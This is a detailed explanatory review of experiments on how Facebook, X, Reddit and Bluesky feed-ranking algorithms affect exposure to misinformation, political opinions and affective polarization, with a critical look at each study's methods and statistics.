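Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed this out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, a letter to *Science*, which had published the experiment. They used a separate Meta dataset to track how often users viewed links to more than a thousand news outlets, and classified the outlets using an independent service's factual accuracy ratings. They estimated that the share of views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by around 24% after the election on 3 November and stayed lower until early March 2021.

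Guess and colleagues found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. Bagchi and colleagues argued that the emergency changes might have caused a considerable part of this gap, and that readers could wrongly conclude that Facebook's ordinary ranking was good at suppressing misinformation.

To estimate how much of the gap the emergency changes could explain, suppose untrustworthy sources supplied 100 views in the chronological feed and 59 in the ranked feed. If the changes had cut the ranked figure by 24% throughout the experiment, it would have been about 78 without them, a gap of 22%. But 40 of the experiment's 91 days came before 3 November. If the cut applied only to the other 51 days, the ranked figure would have been about 68 without the changes, a gap of 32%. On these assumptions, ordinary ranking still showed people less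 untrustworthy content than a chronological feed, but the difference was smaller than the published figure.

This is only a rough guide. Bagchi and colleagues acknowledge that they defined untrustworthy content differently from Guess and colleagues, and that a surge of election misinformation around the vote could have inflated their estimate of the drop. The exact timing of most of the changes is also still secret. *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) describes twelve of them from a leaked congressional memo that Jackson helped to write. Meta withdrew one, which demoted posts with keywords about voter fraud, on 30 November. It rolled back several others in early December, while the experiment was still running, and restored them after the attack on the Capitol on 6 January.

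Jackson reports that Guess and colleagues stood by their methods and results, and said they had always described the findings as more nuanced than Meta suggested. They had also warned in their paper that a different alternative to the existing ranking might produce different results. This doesn't fully answer the criticism that the existing ranking itself changed during the experiment. A better test would compare the two feeds using only the days before the emergency changes.

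Alongside the letter, *Science* published an editorial, *Context matters in social media* (Thorp and Vinson, 2024). The editors wanted a more prominent caveat than a letter would provide, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*.

The criticism weakens the claim about exposure the most. The 40.9% figure is not a reliable description of what Facebook's ranking normally does.

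This problem weakens the results on attitudes less. The emergency changes reduced untrustworthy content in the ranked feed, which probably widened the difference between the two groups. If such content strongly affected people's attitudes, a wider difference should have made the effect easier to detect. However, the changes may also have made the ranked feed less inflammatory than usual. In that case, the experiment compared the chronological feed with an unusually calm version of Facebook, and could have understated how much the normal one polarizes people. The experiments on reshares and like-minded sources could also have understated these effects, because they would have had less inflammatory material to remove.

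For a later paper from the project, *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026), researchers cut people's exposure to untrustworthy sources by about 70% on both platforms for several months. This had no measurable effect on a range of preregistered outcomes, even among people who had previously seen a lot of such content. If a 70% cut doesn't noticeably change attitudes, a 24% cut in the control group probably didn't either.

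But that experiment took place during the same election and has some of the same problems. UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) objects that the experiment's control group also saw a feed that Meta had already cleaned up. The article adds that the study counted only sources that Meta had caught repeatedly posting misinformation. For COVID vaccines, it cites an estimate that unflagged misleading material had 46 times the total impact of what fact-checkers flagged. The experiment doesn't show what removing such unflagged material would do.

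Researchers also cannot rerun the experiments on the platforms as they were in 2020. Munger points out in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?* that Instagram moved to a much more heavily algorithmic feed in the summer of 2021, after the study ended but before its results came out. The Instagram results are therefore weak evidence about the effects of its current feed.

### How independent was the research?

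Meta paid for the study, supplied some of the authors and had a stake in the results. The main safeguards were that the academics took no money from Meta, preregistered their analyses and had the final say over what they wrote. Meta could not block publication. According to Princeton SPIA, it could reject a proposed study only for legal, privacy or feasibility reasons.

Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, the project's outside observer, spent more than 500 hours in its meetings and interviewed people on both sides. He concluded that the research was rigorous and trustworthy but should not be a model for future collaborations, because it was "independence by permission". Wagner explained what this meant in practice in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*.

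The academics never had direct access to raw user-level data. They checked code and watched Meta's researchers run analyses on a shared screen. They also depended on Meta's staff to tell them what data existed. One team asked for data on who was connected to whom and was told no. After *Science* had accepted their paper, a Meta researcher said such data could have been available. Wagner couldn't tell whether Meta had withheld the data or the two sides had misunderstood each other.

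Meta also influenced which results came out first. Its researchers expected the feed experiments to show small effects and recommended finishing those papers before the others. That gave the company a first round of headlines saying that Facebook was not to blame for polarization. Experiments are also quicker to analyse than the project's other data, which was an innocent reason for putting them first.

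Meta then overstated what the papers showed. Nick Clegg, the company's president of global affairs, said they added to evidence that its platforms' key features did not "alone" cause harmful polarization or have meaningful effects on it. *Science* objected to his interpretation, and Wagner agreed, noting that no serious researcher had claimed that social media was the only cause. Meta also said in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) that the outside researchers had full operational and intellectual independence, which is hard to reconcile with Wagner's account.

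None of this gives much reason to think the null results are wrong. Random assignment and preregistration leave little room for a company to hide a large effect, and Wagner, who observed the process closely, trusted the work. Meta's influence on the choice of questions matters more. Some of the academics wanted to invent new kinds of feed and test whether they would reduce polarization or help people recognize what was true. Meta did not allow this, so they could only test simpler changes, such as reordering the feed, removing some of its content or paying people to leave the platform.

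## Why did an experiment on X find an effect when Facebook's did not?

The academics who worked with Meta could run only the experiments the company allowed. On X, users can change their own feeds, so outsiders can run an experiment without the company's help. In 2023 the app had a ranked "For You" tab and a chronological "Following" tab. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid American users to stick to one of the two for about seven weeks. People who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one ended up with more conservative opinions on several current issues than people who stayed on the chronological one. Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one made no detectable difference, and the Meta researchers had tested only that direction.

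### Four groups of users

The survey company YouGov recruited the participants in July 2023, more than six months after Elon Musk bought Twitter and about a year before he endorsed Donald Trump. All of them said they used X at least several times a month. About 76% were using the default ranked feed, and 24% had chosen the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the feeds and offered $2.50 for staying on that feed and completing a second survey. In all, 4,965 people completed the second survey.

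The design amounts to two experiments. Of the 1,206 people who began on the chronological feed, the researchers assigned 580 to the ranked feed and told the other 626 to stay. Of the 3,759 who began on the ranked feed, they assigned 1,841 to the chronological feed and told the other 1,918 to stay.

| | Began chronological, stayed | Began chronological, switched to ranked | Began ranked, stayed | Began ranked, switched to chronological |
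|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republican issues as a share of policy priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Considered the Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Not positive about President Zelensky of Ukraine | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |

Switching the algorithm on raised the priority people gave to Republican issues, such as inflation, immigration and crime, by 4.7 percentage points. It also raised the share who considered the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable by 5.5 points and lowered the share with a positive view of Zelensky by 7.4 points. All three estimates are statistically significant but imprecise, with a 95% interval of 0.8 to 10.2 points for the Trump question.

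Gauthier and colleagues also combined all the questions about policy and current news into one index. It moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95% interval 0.04 to 0.21), enough to take someone from the middle of the population to about the 55th percentile. In an interview for *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* (Dolan, 2026), Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, called the effects small by the usual conventions but pointed out that they appeared after only seven weeks. A measure combining party identity with affective polarization barely changed (−0.004 standard deviations).

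Among people who switched the algorithm off, the index moved by 0.017 standard deviations, which was not significant. This result probably differs from the significant one in the other group by more than chance. Significance in only one group isn't enough to show that, but the published figures imply a 95% interval for switching off of roughly −0.03 to 0.06, which excludes a shift of 0.12 back towards liberal positions.

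Three of the groups in the table have similar numbers, and only the people who stayed on the chronological feed differ. We would expect this pattern if the ranked feed changes opinions quickly and the change then lasts. It would also suggest that the effect levels off, because after seven weeks the people who switched to the ranked feed had numbers close to those of its long-term users. However, people chose their original feed themselves, and only the comparisons between groups with the same original feed are randomized. The similarity between the people who switched and the long-term users could therefore be a coincidence.

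### From the feed to the follow list

Gauthier and colleagues looked at what each feed contained to explain why switching the algorithm on had an effect and switching it off did not. Some participants, 784 at the start of the study and 599 at the end, used a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in both tabs. A language model labelled the posts.

| Share of posts | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
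|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| From news outlets | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |

The tilt to the right was modest. The ranked feed had two or three more conservative posts in every hundred, and liberal posts still outnumbered them by almost two to one. The drop in news was much larger, and it affected both liberal and conservative outlets. The ranked posts also had nearly five times as many likes on average.

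Users then followed some of the people the algorithm showed them. About half of the participants let the researchers see which accounts they followed. Among those who began on the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who switched to the ranked feed followed conservative accounts, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed. The increase was clearest for conservative activists, at 0.18 standard deviations (95% interval 0.05 to 0.32). Switching did not significantly increase follows of liberal accounts or news outlets.

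Liberal activists gained no followers, which is odd because the ranked feed promoted them too, by about three posts in every hundred. Ekaterina Zhuravskaya, another of the researchers, suggested in an interview for T-invariant's *Social Networks* that right-wing content may be more engaging. Another possibility is that people already followed the liberal activists they liked, since their feeds were fairly liberal to begin with.

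A new follow then also changes the chronological feed, because the "Following" tab shows posts from every account a person follows. The extension recorded this tab even for people who were using the ranked feed. By the end of the study, the share of posts from conservative accounts in the "Following" tab was 9.0 percentage points higher for people who had switched to the ranked feed than for people who had stayed on the chronological one (95% interval 2.6 to 15.5). The researchers found no such difference before the experiment. If the people who switched had gone back to the chronological feed, it would have been more conservative than when they left it.

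People who had used the ranked feed all along may have built up follows like these long before the study. Switching to the chronological feed did not significantly change the types of accounts they followed or the share of conservative posts they saw. If this explanation is right, switching the algorithm off fails to change opinions because it leaves the follow list in place.

The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for its later steps is thin. The difference in conservative follows comes from a sample of 556 people and amounts to about ten extra people following conservative accounts among the 270 who switched. The comparison of "Following" tabs probably includes fewer than 200 people.

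The experiment also had no group that switched the algorithm on and then off again. University of St. Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026) reports that users kept following the activists after the algorithm was off, but this combines findings from two groups. One group gained new follows while using the ranked feed. The group that turned the algorithm off kept follows it already had, and nobody knows how many of those came from the algorithm. T-invariant calls the shift in views irreversible in its headline, although Zhuravskaya says in the interview that the researchers can't tell how long it lasts.

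The experiment also does not show that the new follows changed anyone's opinions. The ranked feed might have changed follows and opinions separately, or seeing less news might have affected opinions more than seeing more activists. Zhuravskaya says that separating these causes would require an algorithm that researchers control. People who switched the algorithm off got much of their news back and their opinions did not move, which is some evidence against the news explanation. But that argument only works if opinions can shift back within seven weeks. If opinions persist once they have changed, the follow list may not be needed to explain the asymmetry.

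### How well does the result stand up?

The effect appeared only among people who had turned the algorithm off before the study. They were slightly older than other participants and more likely to be white, have a degree and use X for serious news. These differences don't undermine the effect itself. Judith Möller, a communication researcher quoted in Leibniz-HBI's *Does the X-Feed Influence Political Opinions?*, points out that the study compared people who changed feeds with similar people who did not, rather than with the general population.

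Self-selection is a bigger problem for the asymmetry, because the people who had the algorithm switched on and those who had it switched off came from different populations. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted each population to match the other's demographics, and the asymmetry remained. They also estimated how likely each person was to have chosen the chronological feed, given their background, and found that this likelihood did not predict how strongly people responded. But they acknowledge they cannot rule out differences they did not measure. For example, people who want more control over what they see might both choose the chronological feed and react differently when they lose it. Belén Laspra, a philosopher at the University of Oviedo, raises the same concern in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions*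 (2026).

A related problem is that many of the chronological users had probably tried the ranked feed, which is the default, and left it. If so, the experiment measured what happens when people return to the algorithm, rather than the effect of "initial exposure" that the paper describes. Celia Díaz Catalán, a sociologist also quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, notes that the study doesn't show how the algorithm would affect someone new to X.

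Another weakness is that the study had only 1,206 participants, so the estimate for the index had to reach about 0.085 s.d. to count as significant. If the true effect were 0.05, a study of this size would detect it only about one time in five, and the estimate would then be at least 70% too large. So even if the effect is real, it could easily be smaller than 0.12. The researchers chose the sample size based on their budget, without formally calculating how many people they needed.

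The first survey also left out the questions about priorities, Trump and Ukraine, so the researchers could not check directly that the groups started with the same views on the issues where opinions later shifted. The groups were well balanced on party identity and feelings towards the parties, which the survey did cover, and random assignment makes a large initial difference unlikely. The index also gives some protection against a chance finding on a single question, because it combines all the questions and its result would rarely occur by chance (p = 0.004).

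Participants' honesty about which feed they used is less of a concern. About 85% said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time, and browser extension data showed that 89% of the people who ran the extension were on the right one. Ignoring the assignment would in any case tend to make the effect look smaller. Participants knew which feed they had, and some might have answered differently knowing they were in a study. But the people who switched the algorithm off knew this too, and their answers did not change.

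About 22% of people dropped out between the two surveys. The rate was 22.7% among people who had to switch feeds and 20.9% among those who did not, a difference that falls short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.077). Möller, quoted by Leibniz-HBI, overstates this gap in saying that people who had to switch were significantly more likely to leave. Gauthier and colleagues calculated how far uneven dropout could have distorted their estimates and concluded that it did not explain the results.

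### Why did Democrats' views not move?

When the researchers split the sample by party, Republicans and Independents accounted for the effect, and Democrats' views hardly changed. They warn that the sample is too small to test such differences reliably. If the pattern is real, the effect on Republicans and Independents was larger than the average of 0.12 s.d. Democrats made up 46% of the sample, so if their views did not change at all, everyone else's would have shifted by about 0.2 s.d.

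The slant of the feeds does not explain this pattern, because opinions moved among Republicans and Independents, whose feeds shifted less to the right than Democrats' did. The ranked feed raised the conservative share of political posts from 52.4% to 54.2% for Republicans and Independents, and from 5.4% to 9.3% for Democrats.

Gauthier and colleagues suggest that Republicans and Independents were more receptive than Democrats to what they saw. Zhuravskaya told T-invariant that "you can mostly persuade those who are in doubt", a familiar finding in media research. Democrats' answers to one of the questions were also unlikely to change, since very few of them would call the investigations into Trump unacceptable whatever they read. The effect on that question seemed strongest among Trump's more loyal supporters, which looks more like strengthening an existing view than changing someone's mind.

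If receptiveness is the reason, the direction of the effect depends on both the content and the audience. An algorithm that promoted both sides equally might push each party's supporters further towards their own side, or the effects might cancel out on average.

### Does it apply to X today, or to other platforms?

The experiment took place in 2023, and platforms can change their algorithms without telling anyone, so its results may not describe X today. The ranked feed still seems to lean the same way, though. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) found that "For You" contained about 14% more political content than "Following" and amplified right-leaning content by more than 22% for left-leaning users. The audit did not measure opinions, so nobody knows whether the feed's effect on them has changed.

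Gauthier and colleagues say that the effects are specific to the platform and depend partly on its owner's preferences. They cannot tell whether X promoted conservative posts on purpose or whether those posts attracted more engagement. In comments to Science Media Centre Spain, the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi favours the second explanation and adds that ranking by engagement could benefit other political positions in other countries. Twitter's own audit, which used data from 2020, found a rightward lean in most of the countries studied, which suggests that the lean predates Musk's ownership.

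### Do the X and Facebook results conflict?

Guess and colleagues found no significant change in attitudes when they replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one on Facebook and Instagram, and Gauthier and colleagues found none when they did the same on X. The X study did find an effect among people who switched from a chronological feed to a ranked one, but no one in the Meta study made that switch.

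Neither study found a change in affective polarization. The published figures for switching the algorithm on at X imply a margin of error of about 0.04 standard deviations for the measure that includes affective polarization, close to the 0.03 in the Facebook experiments. People's priorities and their opinions on stories then in the news did change on X. Möller tells Leibniz-HBI that this is typical of media effects, since newspapers and television also influence which issues people think are important more readily than they influence party loyalty.

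The choice of outcomes can explain only part of the difference between the studies. Some outcomes in the Meta studies could have stayed the same despite a change of the kind seen on X. Issue polarization, for example, measures only the gap between the parties' supporters. Suppose Democrats average 30 and Republicans 70 on a scale from 0 (liberal) to 100 (conservative). If everyone moves four points to the right, the gap is still 40. If only Republicans move, it grows to 44, which a precise enough survey would detect. Democrats moved little on X, so the pattern there would probably have increased issue polarization somewhat.

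An experiment can also find no effect on individuals even though the debate as a whole changes. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) finds that a chronological feed makes political debate less segregated, because users spread their attention more evenly across the prominent accounts they already follow. This is a change in who engages with whom, which can happen while people's feelings about the parties stay the same.

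The results from the two platforms also overlap more than the headlines suggest. Nyhan and colleagues, who reduced posts from like-minded sources on Facebook, could rule out effects of 0.12 s.d. or more on all eight of their main outcomes. The X estimate is right at that limit, and the lower part of its interval, from 0.04 to 0.12, covers effects too small for them to rule out on all eight. For another 18 outcomes, about which they had weaker expectations, they could rule out only effects of 0.18 or more. An effect as large as the one on X could have gone undetected in some of these tests.

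This argument has limits, because the 0.12 figure has to be large enough to cover the least precisely estimated outcome. The other seven main estimates were close to zero, and the researchers could generally rule out effects of 0.1 on those outcomes. In *New research on social media during the 2020 election, and my predictions*, Eckles had predicted effects of 0.02 s.d. or less on every survey outcome, and most of the results were compatible with that. If the true effect on X is near 0.12, X in 2023 probably influenced some opinions more than Facebook did in 2020.

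Gauthier and colleagues think their follow-list mechanism helps explain why the Facebook experiment found no effect. Long-standing users had already joined the groups and followed the Pages that the algorithm suggested, so a chronological feed would keep showing them the same sources. The team adds that this might be why some experiments that pay people to leave Facebook have found political effects, since leaving cuts people off from those sources too. But leaving also removes everything else on the platform. In 2020, leaving Facebook seemed to reduce support for Trump, but that result did not meet the significance threshold set in advance.

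The mechanism explains the like-minded experiment less well. The demoted sources would have included most of the partisan ones that an algorithm had led people to follow. If those sources were keeping people's opinions from changing, cutting their posts by about a third should have shifted those opinions at least a little, but the experiment detected no change in attitudes.

A simpler difference, the share of posts about politics, may matter more. About half of the posts in the X feeds were political, compared with about 14% of what the control group saw on Facebook. The two teams classified posts differently, but the gap is large enough that changing the algorithm on X probably altered far more of what people read about politics. The timing also differed. The Facebook experiments covered the end of a presidential campaign, while the X experiment ran in the summer before an election year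 and asked about criminal cases against Trump that were still unfolding.

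## What happens when researchers change the ranking themselves?

Gauthier and colleagues could compare only the two feeds that X already offered. A newer method lets outsiders write their own ranking and test it on people's real feeds, again without the company's help. Two large experiments have used it, and in both, some of the new rankings made people slightly less hostile to the other party.

### How to reorder someone else's feed

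The method uses a browser extension, a small program that participants install on their computers, much like an ad blocker. When a participant opens X, the extension intercepts the batch of posts the site sends and forwards it to the researchers' server before the posts appear on the screen. Software there, often a language model, scores each post for the feature the researchers want to study. The server then reorders the posts and returns them to the extension, which displays them as if X had chosen that order.

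The control group's feeds load with the same delay but keep their original order. Without that delay, a difference between the groups might only reflect how people react to a slower website.

The extension cannot access all of the platform's posts, so researchers who want to add posts must collect them separately. It also does not work in phone apps, where most people use social media.

### Moving hostile posts up or down

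Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to change how many hostile political posts 1,256 American users of X saw during the 2024 presidential campaign (*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, 2025). Their preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), explains how they defined "hostile". A language model picked out the political posts and checked each for eight features, such as animosity towards the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisanship. A post with at least four counted as hostile. For example, a post would count if it called the other party's voters enemies, urged people not to befriend them, rejected any compromise and cheered a politician for ignoring a court.

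The study had two parallel experiments, each with its own control group. In one, with 727 people, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that concerns about censorship led the team to move posts rather than remove them. In the other, with 529 people, the extension inserted hostile posts that agreed with the participant's own politics. The team took these posts from other participants' feeds. Everyone kept their normal feed for three days, and then the changes ran for seven.

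Hostile posts had made up about 11% of what participants saw. The first experiment cut exposure to them by 91%, and the second raised it by 23%.

People who saw fewer hostile posts ended up more than 2 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, and people who saw more ended up more than 2 degrees colder. Democrats and Republicans responded similarly. Anger and sadness also shifted by around 4 or 5 points out of 100 in short surveys inside the feed, but not in the survey after the experiment.

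The estimates are imprecise, with 95% intervals in the preprint of 0.15 to 4.06 degrees for the warming and 0.17 to 4.79 for the cooling. As in the study by Gauthier and colleagues, the samples were small enough that significant estimates may exaggerate the true effect. Some effect is still fairly certain, because if hostile posts did nothing, two separate experiments would both give significant results in the predicted directions only about once in 1,600 tries. Participants are also unlikely to have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted, since 74% said they noticed no change in their experience of X.

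It is less clear whether a calmer feed makes people use X less. The preprint found no significant change in time spent on X or in likes, but The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, which covers the published version, reports that people with calmer feeds spent less time on X and liked fewer posts. Beckwith notes in *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X's feed can alter political attitudes* that no one knows how long the warmer feelings lasted.

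### Five new rankings on three platforms

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge ran much longer, from September 2024 to February 2025, and covered Facebook and Reddit as well as X. Stray and colleagues held a contest for ranking designs, picked three winners and added two designs of their own. They randomly assigned 9,386 Americans to one of the five rankings or to a control group with the normal feeds. The table shows how each ranking changed the team's index of affective polarization, with 95% intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

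| Ranking | What it did | Change in index (s.d.) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | −0.015 | −0.052 to 0.022 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, threats and moral outrage | −0.042 | −0.075 to −0.009 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied party stereotypes, such as a Republican defending abortion rights | −0.020 | −0.057 to 0.017 |
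| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones likely to appeal to both parties | −0.011 | −0.046 to 0.024 |
| Add News | Inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets of varied politics | −0.044 | −0.077 to −0.011 |

All five estimates point towards less polarization, but only two are statistically significant on their own. Pooled across the five rankings, the index fell by 0.027 standard deviations and the thermometer gap between the parties fell by about 1.5 degrees.

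This pooling, which Stray and colleagues had preregistered, makes the estimate more precise. It tests whether rankings like these reduce polarization on average, but it can't identify the best one. The team's post, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, says the experiment was too small to tell the rankings apart. For instance, the difference between Add News and Diverse Approval could easily be due to chance.

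The pooled result is fairly weak. Its confidence interval runs from almost no change to a fall of 0.05 standard deviations, and it would not remain statistically significant after a strict correction for testing ten primary outcomes.

### How 0.027 s.d. and 1.5 degrees fit together

The two pooled figures seem inconsistent. According to the supplement, the thermometer gap has a standard deviation of 35 degrees, so a fall of 1.48 degrees is 0.042 standard deviations, about one and a half times the change in the index.

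How the team built the index seems to explain this. It combines four answers about how warmly people feel towards each party and how comfortable they are having friends from each. The team converted each answer into standard deviations and then averaged them, counting warmth towards one's own party as more polarized and warmth towards the other as less. An average of several answers varies less from person to person than a single answer does. The team does not appear to have rescaled the average, so the 0.027 is probably in units of a single answer's standard deviation, which is larger than the index's own.

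The published components support this reading. Feelings towards people's own party fell by 0.028 and feelings towards the other party rose by 0.025, an average change of about 0.027. If the two sets of feelings are unrelated, the index has a standard deviation of about 0.6, and the effect would be about 0.045 standard deviations.

The 0.042 figure is therefore the better one to compare with the Facebook experiments. Their margin of error for affective polarization was about 0.03 s.d., so they would probably have detected an effect of 0.042. But the 1.5-degree fall is not significant at the 5% level. Its interval runs from a fall of 3.0 degrees to a rise of 0.1, so the true effect could easily be too small for the Facebook experiments to detect.

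The components also show that about half of the fall in the index came from people cooling towards their own party, which is less obviously an improvement. If the 1.5 degrees divides in the same way, feelings towards the other party warmed by about 0.7 degrees. That is roughly a third of the warming Piccardi and colleagues found on X, where they measured only feelings towards the other party.

### Who stayed, and how much of their feed changed

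About 17,000 people installed the extension, and the 9,386 are those who kept it for at least a week. Only 5,700 people completed the survey before the November election, and only 3,739 completed the one before the January inauguration.

The early departures can't have biased the comparison, because everyone had their normal feed for at least the first two weeks. Later departures could have, but response rates to the follow-up surveys differed by only 0.3 percentage points between people with new rankings and the control group. The two groups could still have lost different kinds of people, although the team found no sign of this in the characteristics it measured. The dropouts did make the estimates less precise, and they limit whom the results describe. The people who remained were willing to keep a research tool on their computers, and 62% were Democrats or leaned Democratic.

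The rankings also covered less of people's social media use than "six months on three platforms" suggests. Three of the five rankings did not start until October and did not reach Facebook until 21 October, two weeks before the election. The extension worked only in Chrome on a computer, where participants spent an average of eight or nine minutes a day on the three sites combined. About half said they spent more than 90 minutes a day on social media overall. A ranking that also covered their phones might have a much larger effect, though not necessarily in proportion to the extra time.

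It is also unclear which platform produced the effect. Among people who had not used X on their computers before the changes began, the index fell by only 0.015 s.d., which was not statistically significant. This might suggest that X was responsible, but the fall returned to 0.027 s.d. when the team added people who had used X for up to five minutes a week.

### What else changed

The new rankings had no significant effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy for the other party or support for political violence. They also did not change how much support for violence people expected from the other party. Even Add News did not improve scores on a quiz about recent headlines. The quiz result for the five rankings together was less precise than most of the others, with a margin of error of about 0.09 standard deviations. People's general trust in others, a secondary outcome, rose by 1.7 points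 out of 100.

People's reported experiences of the platforms worsened by 0.038 standard deviations on an index of whether they had recently felt a meaningful connection, learned something useful, seen something that affected them badly or seen content they considered bad for the world. The statistical evidence for this decline is stronger than for the fall in polarization. The decline came mainly from Add News and Challenging Stereotypes, which both added posts to people's feeds from accounts they had not chosen to follow. The Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic ranking reduced polarization without a significant decline in people's experience.

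The rankings had small, mixed effects on the time people spent on each platform. Stray and colleagues report that people spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. They present these figures as averages over all five rankings, but the supplement lists almost identical figures for the two Uprank Bridging rankings alone. A simple average of the five separate estimates gives a fall of about 0.3 minutes on Facebook and 0.1 on Reddit, and a rise of only 0.1 on X. One ranking, Diverse Approval, reduced time on X by half a minute. The paper's finding that a less polarizing feed can increase use of X therefore holds for some of the rankings but may be weaker overall.

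### Can a feed favour posts that both sides like?

Diverse Approval tries to put into practice a popular proposal called bridging-based ranking, which rewards posts that win approval from people who usually disagree. Engagement ranking can favour a post even when all the reactions to it come from one camp.

X already uses this idea for Community Notes, which are short notes that users write to correct or add context to misleading posts. Wojcik and colleagues' *Birdwatch* (2022) describes an early version. Other users rate each note, and the software fits a formula to the ratings:

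predicted rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

This is a form of matrix factorization, the technique that Faverjon and colleagues used to predict which news sites people would share. The software infers all the numbers from the ratings, without information about anyone's party. If mostly left-leaning users like a note, the viewpoint term accounts for their support, and the note's helpfulness score rises little. The software selects notes by that score alone.

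Suppose 80 left-leaning and 20 right-leaning users rate two notes. The first gets favourable ratings from 95% of the left-leaning users and 10% of the right-leaning users, or 78 in total. The second gets favourable ratings from 65% of each group, or 65 in total. The first note would win a simple vote, but a bridging algorithm would rank the second higher.

In surveys, people with different politics found the notes selected by this method more helpful than those selected by a non-bridging algorithm. That is good evidence that the method finds notes both sides value, but it doesn't show that reading them improves how the sides feel about each other. Ovadya and Thorburn make the case for the approach in *Bridging Systems* (2023), but acknowledge that evidence for diverse approval as a signal is limited.

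Stray and colleagues could not collect ratings from both Democrats and Republicans for every post, so they used a language model to estimate them. The model rated how valuable, interesting and engaging an average Democrat and an average Republican would find each post, on a scale from 1 to 5. Posts qualified if they scored at least 3 with both. The team did not systematically check these estimates against real people's opinions.

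Diverse Approval had the smallest estimated effect of the five rankings, but this is weak evidence about bridging in general. The language model may have wrongly predicted what people would like, and the interval for Diverse Approval includes an effect as large as that of Add News.

### What if people follow the other side?

Two earlier experiments changed whom people followed rather than the algorithm. In 2018, the sociologist Chris Bail and colleagues paid American partisans on Twitter to follow, for a month, an automated account that shared messages from politicians and opinion leaders on the other side. Republicans became more conservative, as *Prestige, Pride, and Belief* also recounts. Democrats became slightly more liberal, but the change was not statistically significant.

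The economist Ro'ee Levy (2021) offered Facebook users subscriptions to news outlets from the opposing political side. According to Stray and colleagues, the offer reduced polarization by 0.96 degrees, or about 0.03 standard deviations. Levy found no evidence that the outlets changed people's political opinions. Facebook's algorithm was less likely to show people posts from the opposing outlets they had subscribed to, which probably weakened the effect.

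The two results are compatible because Bail and colleagues' finding concerns views on policy, while Levy's concerns feelings about the other party. The type of source may also matter. Politicians and opinion leaders often write to rally their own side, and an opponent who reads them may become more convinced that the other side is wrong. News outlets also publish material that doesn't attack the reader's party. Neither experiment tested this explanation.

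### Building a feed on an open platform

Browser extensions are a workaround for platforms that give researchers no access. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative on open social networks such as Bluesky, which let outsiders build parts of the service, including the algorithm that ranks a feed. Researchers can therefore run their own recommender on the live network.

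William Brady and colleagues tested different feed rankings with about 2,000 Bluesky users for eight weeks around the 2024 election. They randomly assigned each person an engagement-ranked feed, a chronological feed or a feed that limited the reach of politically extreme accounts. According to Kellogg Insight's *Can we take the doom out of scrolling*, the third feed reduced the outsized influence of accounts that engagement ranking tends to amplify, without screening out controversial posts or seeking a balance of political views.

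Engagement ranking increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it, compared with the chronological feed, according to Northwestern Institute for Policy Research's *Detox for social media redesigning and diversifying feeds*. It also made people worse at judging social norms. The feed that limited extreme accounts gave people a more accurate idea of how acceptable others found toxic posts, according to Northwestern University's *Researchers found that diversifying social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026). After the election, people with this feed also enjoyed Bluesky more than people with the engagement-ranked feed did.

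Engagement ranking did not significantly change what people posted, liked or shared. It did change their beliefs about other people's standards, which could eventually change their behaviour if they adapt to the norms they think they see. Eight weeks was not long enough to show such a change.

### Why do some changes move feelings and others not?

In comments to Science Media Centre Spain for *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation*, the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi suggests that the kind of content matters most. Changing how much people see from each political side often does little, but changing how much animosity they see has a measurable effect. The results from X fit this well. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, moving constructive posts up had a larger estimated effect when the ranking also moved toxic posts down,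 but the difference between the two rankings was not significant.

Results from Facebook complicate this explanation, because the chronological feed and the experiment by Nyhan and colleagues both reduced uncivil content there without detectably changing how people felt about the parties. The difference may again be partly due to the larger share of politics in feeds on X. Piccardi and colleagues recruited only people whose feeds were at least 5% political, and about a third of the posts those people saw were political. Hostile political posts alone took up almost as much of their feeds as all political content did on Facebook, so removing nearly all of them was a much bigger change than reducing incivility on Facebook.

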